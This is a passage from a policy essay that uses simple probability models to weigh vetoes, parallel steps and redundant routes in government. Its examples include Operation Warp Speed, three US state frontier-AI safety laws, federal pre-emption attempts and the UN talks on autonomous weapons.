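| 10 | 0.35 | 0.0001 | 0.31 |

The first check is clearly worth having, the second adds a little, and the third does more harm than good. With seventy checks, almost no proposals would pass, good or bad. The best number of checks rises if mistakes do more damage or if checks get better at separating good proposals from bad. The table's figures depend on each check catching different mistakes. If two agencies rely on the same consultant, the second agency's check mostly adds delay.

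IFP's *How to Be a Policy Entrepreneur in the American Vetocracy* argues that poor implementation is only part of what limits the US government's ability to achieve its goals. It describes the US as a vetocracy, a system in which too many people can block a decision. This supports the case for removing steps where clearances have simply accumulated. Vetoes also protect some people more than others. A large AI company can afford to contest every stage of a regulation, while a dismissed clerk may never hear that the regulation exists. Inaction also harms people, but no official has to take responsibility for that harm.

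Consent and rights don't fit the table well. An appeal against an AI's decision may be worth keeping even if it slows down a beneficial programme, because the person appealing has a claim to a fair hearing whatever the average result. A policy that avoids its opponents also may not outlast its sponsor. For example, the next president rescinded the 2023 executive order on AI with a signature. A law would have taken longer to pass but been much harder to repeal.

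Even Hogwood and Gunn, who wanted policy chains to have few links and a single agency, defended control from the top by arguing that voters had elected the people there. Their argument is weaker when an unelected official or a company removes steps or actors from the chain, or when elected leaders treat one vote as permission to avoid all later ones.

The case for removing a clearance is strongest when the policy is easy to reverse, its effects will soon be visible, and another actor already checks for the same mistakes. A trial requirement to publish data on automation meets these conditions, but a power to shut down companies' AI systems does not, because a mistake could do serious damage and officials could abuse the power. A government can also limit an agency's veto without removing the agency from the process, by letting it comment but not block, or by treating its silence after sixty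 days as agreement. Another option is to let a programme start and have auditors examine it after a year, which works well for benefit payments but badly for anything irreversible.

For gradual disempowerment, it matters especially who holds the clearance, because votes, juries and union ballots are some of the ways people exercise the influence they could lose. Abolishing these to act faster would cause part of the harm the remedy was meant to prevent. Removing a veto held by an AI company or a redundant federal office would not cause that harm.

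### Reaching structural causes

Short chains work best where many users depend on a few suppliers. A levy on AI chips could in principle raise the cost of automation for every employer in a country. The government would need to collect it from only a handful of sellers, and nobody would have to define AI revenue or inspect a bank. The levy would act on a structural cause by changing the incentive for all competitors at once, so a company that kept its staff would not be at a disadvantage within that country.

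But the levy would also fall as heavily on a hospital's diagnostic system as on software that replaces clerks. Smugglers would have a new reason to evade it, and employers could rent computing power abroad. If AI keeps getting cheaper at its recent rate, a levy that doubled the cost of using it would lose its effect in a little over three months. The government would have to keep raising it and would need political support each time.

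The few suppliers also have little control over how customers use their products. An AI developer can give a bank a model that explains its reasoning and invites disagreement, but it cannot make the bank give its loan officers time to disagree. The EU's rules for general-purpose models reach developers quickly because they apply directly to them, but this also leaves most decisions about how the models are used to others. Similarly, export controls might slow the spread of AI in China, but an American bank would still have the same competitors and the same reasons to replace its loan officers.

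## Running steps at the same time and keeping several routes open

A government can also keep the same actors and rearrange the steps. People call three such arrangements "parallel", though their odds of success are very different. Suppose a programme asks three agencies at once, and each has an independent 0.9 chance of agreeing.

| What the programme needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| All three agencies | 0.729 |
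| Any two of them | 0.972 |
| Any one of them | 0.999 |

A programme that needs all three to agree has the same 0.729 chance whether it asks them together or one after another. Asking them together saves time and, unlike removing steps, keeps any checks worth having.

### Saving time when every step is required

If three steps average six months each and run one after another, the programme takes 18 months on average. If they start together, it takes only as long as the slowest step. Suppose the steps' durations are exponentially distributed, which means that an unfinished step is as likely to finish next month as it was in its first month. On average, the first step to finish takes two months, the second takes another three because only two steps are still running, and the last takes another six, for a total of 11 months.

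Running steps at the same time saves more time in longer chains. The twelve-link chain described earlier took 48 months on average. If all its links could start at once, it would take about 11 months. If the opportunity also had a 1 in 36 chance each month of disappearing for good, starting all the links at once would raise the chance of finishing in time from 27 to 73 percent. So when a remedy has a deadline, saving time improves its odds, even if no actor becomes more willing to act.

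Few chains can start every link at once. An inspector, for example, cannot check a tax return before a company files it. If the twelve links were split into four groups of three, and each group could start only after the previous one finished, the chain would take 27.5 months on average. The EU worked on several links of its AI Act at the same time, but the high-risk rules still had to wait for the slowest of them.

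Starting early also wastes money when a programme fails. Suppose each of three steps costs $1 million and has a 0.5 chance of success. A government that takes them one at a time can stop at the first failure, so it spends $1.75 million on average, compared with $3 million if it starts all three together. If each step has a 0.9 chance, taking them one at a time costs $2.71 million on average, so starting together adds only $0.29 million.

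### What Operation Warp Speed paid for

The US government accepted this kind of waste in Operation Warp Speed, its programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. Companies normally wait until they know a vaccine works before manufacturing it on a large scale. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by federal auditors, companies in the programme started large-scale manufacturing during clinical trials, and in some cases the government took the financial risk. Some companies also overlapped the phases of their trials or ran animal studies alongside tests on people.

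The programme kept the main checks. Every company tested its vaccine in a small trial before starting a large one, and the Food and Drug Administration authorised the first two vaccines only after trials showed about 95 percent efficacy. The first Americans outside the trials received a dose on 14 December 2020, seven months after the government announced the programme.

By the end of that year the government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. It is hard to tell how much of this went towards speeding up the work because, as WGCU (2021) reported, the government did not list its support for early manufacturing separately from research and bulk purchases. Some of the money went to vaccines that did not help Americans in the first year. The government awarded $1.2 billion to AstraZeneca, whose vaccine never received US authorisation, and $1.6 billion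 to Novavax, whose vaccine received it only in July 2022. Pfizer wanted no money in advance, only an assured market if its vaccine worked.

Doing everything at once also strained supplies. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March. GAO found shortages of factories and trained staff. Representatives of one vaccine factory said they had waited four to twelve weeks for items that used to arrive within a week.

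Starting early on AI policy would cost far less than building a vaccine factory. A government could spend $10 million on training inspectors while a bill was still before the legislature. If the bill had a 0.4 chance of passing, the government would waste $6 million on average, and it would gain a head start of perhaps a year if the bill passed. Legislators might reasonably object to officials preparing for a law that had not passed, so the training would probably need their separate approval.

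### When one route is enough

Warp Speed also backed six vaccines, any one of which could have been useful without the others. If a programme has m independent routes to its goal and each has a chance Q of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − Q)ᵐ

If three independent routes each have a 0.2 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488. This is the same formula as for persistence, with different routes in place of repeated requests.

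The political scientist Martin Landau used this reasoning to defend duplication in government in his 1969 article "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap". It opens with a flight whose rudder malfunctioned and whose pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Landau thought that eliminating overlap between agencies, as administrative reformers of the time wanted, left government with no protection when one of them failed. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes his argument that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" can produce "geometric increases in reliability".

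A backup reduces the chance of total failure by a larger proportion when each part is already reliable. In an example by Jonathan Bendor, quoted on the blog Farnam Street, a car has two independent brake circuits that each fail one time in ten, so both fail together only one time in a hundred. But if two independent policy routes each fail eight times in ten, both fail 64 times in a hundred. Supporters would need eleven such routes to have a 90 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

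Landau later accepted that duplication takes resources. Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, recommended looking for the failures that could bring down a whole programme and adding backups against them. They mention that Chrysler had set up an assembly line with no stock of spare parts, and a strike then left 21,000 workers idle at plants that were not on strike.

Backups are also much less useful if one event can disable them all. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) discusses the DC-10, an airliner with three hydraulic systems. Engineers had thought it practically impossible for all three to fail, but in 1989 the tail engine broke apart and its fragments cut the lines of all three.

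Suppose there is a 0.3 chance of an event that blocks every route, and each route has a 0.2 chance of succeeding if the event does not happen.

| Number of routes | Independent routes | With a 0.3 chance that all are blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.140 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.252 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.342 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.471 |
| 10 | 0.893 | 0.625 |

However many routes supporters add, their chance of success cannot exceed 0.70. Halving the chance of the blocking event raises their chance of success about as much as adding a fourth route when they have three, and several times as much as adding an eleventh when they have ten.

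A forecaster should avoid counting the common cause twice. If the 0.2 came from a record that already included blocked years, each route must have had a 0.286 chance in the other years, and three routes together would have an overall 0.445 chance of success instead of 0.342.

### Three state laws

Three US states have passed similar laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models). The laws place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The dates and deadlines below for California and New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

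| Law | Takes effect | Published safety framework | Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Annual outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Required | 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Required | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Required from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | Required from 1 January 2028 |

A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), developers in Illinois must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and must send the state government summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois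 Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the state's maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Each law applies to any developer whose models people in the state can use. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that this covers effectively every major frontier developer in the world. A published framework is public everywhere, so if courts struck down two of the laws, the third could still make developers publish one. From 2028 there will be three routes to a published framework but only one, the Illinois law, to an outside audit. If Illinois repeals or weakens its law, no other state's law will replace the audit requirement.

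The routes are not independent either. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as modelled in significant part on the other two, so a drafting mistake in California's could well appear in all three. A larger limitation is that the laws deal with catastrophes and serious incidents, so a developer could comply with all three while its customers replaced their staff with AI. For structural AI risk, the laws are mainly useful as a test of whether a few states can regulate an industry by acting separately.

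### Federal pre-emption

The most obvious common cause is federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November 2026 that the main attempts at pre-emption over the past year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which was a statute.

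President Trump signed the order in December 2025. It created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

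A threat of pre-emption may weaken a law without any court ruling. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. In May 2026, before any ruling, the state replaced it with a law based on notices that, according to EPIC, removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits were probably not the only reason, because Colorado had already postponed the original law once.

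Congress can override the states, and a bipartisan House bill would do so in part. The June draft, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. In November Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. The Democrats take over the House in January 2027, and the bill is being rewritten in this direction, according to Broadband Breakfast.

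Supporters would still have what they wanted if Congress pre-empted the state laws with a federal law that did the same job. In the example of three routes with a 0.2 chance each and a 0.3 chance that Congress blocks them all, the overall chance would be 0.342 if Congress put nothing in their place. If it passed a federal replacement with a 0.5 chance of working, the overall chance would rise to 0.342 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.49, almost exactly what it would be with no risk of pre-emption. If the federal law instead set a floor, a minimum that states could exceed, it would mostly be an additional route.

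The bill would also leave states free to regulate the companies and people who use AI. A state could probably still require a bank to give its loan officers time to review an AI's recommendations, unless courts read "developer" broadly enough to include the bank. Many remedies for structural AI risk are rules of this kind, so this bill threatens them less than it threatens safety frameworks.

Supporters can also choose a mix of routes that Congress could not block all at once. Warp Speed picked vaccines based on different technologies, so one scientific problem was less likely to ruin all six. If a union agreement that federal pre-emption could not affect replaced one of the three state laws in the example, and its chance of success were also 0.2, the overall chance would rise from 0.342 to 0.402. However, a union agreement protects only the workers it covers, so the change would be an improvement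 only if the two routes were worth about the same.

### When some of the actors are enough

Many agreements can begin once a certain number of parties have joined. If n states each have an independent chance p of joining, the chance that at least k of them do is

P = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up from j = k to j = n

With ten states, the number required makes an enormous difference.

| States required, out of ten | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
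|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.349 |
| At least 9 | 0.011 | 0.149 | 0.736 |
| At least 8 | 0.055 | 0.383 | 0.930 |
| At least 7 | 0.172 | 0.650 | 0.987 |

If a plan involves ten states that are each likely to join, letting it go ahead without three of them can raise its chance of success from one in three to near certainty. This helps much less when the typical state is as likely to refuse as to join, because seven or more of the ten will then rarely take part.

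A lower threshold helps only when some states refuse and others still join. If all ten states would join in normal times but a recession or a war would deter them all, an agreement that needs seven of them is no more likely to start than one that needs all ten.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, show how hard it is to get everyone to agree. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. On 21 November 2026, the parties agreed to start drafting rules, after 13 years of discussion according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026).

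Governments did not agree that the rules would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide its legal status. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, more than the 86 that would make a two-thirds majority of the 128 parties. But the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law was enough.

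*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the conference's final night. A clear majority had earlier backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By two in the morning the "protocol" had become an "instrument", but the text still mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Governments had avoided a refusal by accepting a severely weakened text. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", which is fair compared with the previous 13 years, although it fell well short of what most governments had asked for.

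More support from the other 126 states would hardly have helped. Even if all of them were certain to agree and the United States and Russia each had an independent 0.3 chance of agreeing, the chance of consensus would be only 0.09.

Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere. Governments did this with landmines. In 1996 the members of the same convention agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the convention, and 122 signed the resulting treaty in December 1997. The treaty needed 40 ratifications and took effect in March 1999, without the United States, Russia or China.

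The absence of those three was a serious loss because they had some of the largest stocks of mines. Their absence also made it harder for other countries to stay in the treaty. In 2025 Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave.

An international agreement to limit how far companies hand decisions to AI could have the same weakness. Suppose two of ten states have 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and the other eight share the rest equally. If the agreement takes effect once seven states join, and the seven are all from the smaller eight, it would cover only 17.5 percent of the computing power. Its members might also lose business to the states that stayed out, which would give them a reason to leave.

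Negotiators can make a treaty's entry into force depend on the size of the countries that ratify it as well as their number. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by 55 countries, including enough developed ones to account for 55 percent of developed countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. This prevented the protocol from taking effect with only small emitters, but it also gave blocking power back to the largest ones. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, and it did so more than seven years after it was adopted.

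A small group can still influence outsiders who want something from it. Three of the fifty US states can regulate nearly every major AI developer because developers want customers there. Similarly, a group of countries with rich consumers might require foreign companies to keep people in charge of certain decisions about its citizens. It would not have this influence over a foreign army, or over a foreign company's decisions about its own staff.

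### The costs of duplication

The usual objection to letting each state act separately is that their rules will conflict, but the three state laws do not conflict much so far. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and effectively a national standard. But each state could eventually define an incident differently, and a developer cannot always satisfy conflicting rules by obeying the strictest. One state might require a company to keep records of decisions for an auditor while another requires it to delete them to protect privacy.

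Despite these drawbacks, duplication can reveal mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau's advice to follow several competing strategies "both simultaneously and separately", because each is an experiment that needs a comparison. The three state laws are a poor experiment of this kind because the same developers have to obey all of them. If those developers' safety improves after 2028, nobody will be able to compare companies that had Illinois's audits with similar ones that did not. Laws on employers would make a better experiment, because a bank that operates in only one state has to follow only that state's rules.

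Several agencies with the same job may each do less of it. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that backups can make a system less reliable if the people in it rely on one another to do the work. The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar argument about guards at nuclear sites, adding that backups can fail together and that managers who feel protected may take more risks. A simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three concerns, including that backups can fail together. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that such effects occur but notes that more guards could still bring a substantial benefit. With AI laws, the risk seems greatest where an agency can assume that another state has already read a developer's report.

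Staff and money are also limited. Suppose campaigners could give one bill a 0.4 chance of passing by working on nothing else. If they split their time between three bills, any one of which would be enough, the split is worthwhile only if each bill has at least a 0.157 chance. At 0.2 each, they have a 0.488 chance that at least one passes. At 0.15, they have a 0.386 chance and would do better with one bill. Bowen's advice to concentrate on one small programme is therefore strongest for a group so small that dividing it leaves nobody able to finish the work.

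If regulators in three states can hire only twelve people between them who can check a safety framework properly, an office of four in each state may be too small to challenge a large developer. The states could instead share the twelve specialists and keep their separate laws. If a court struck down one law, the other two would remain, but any fault the specialists missed would go unnoticed in all three states.
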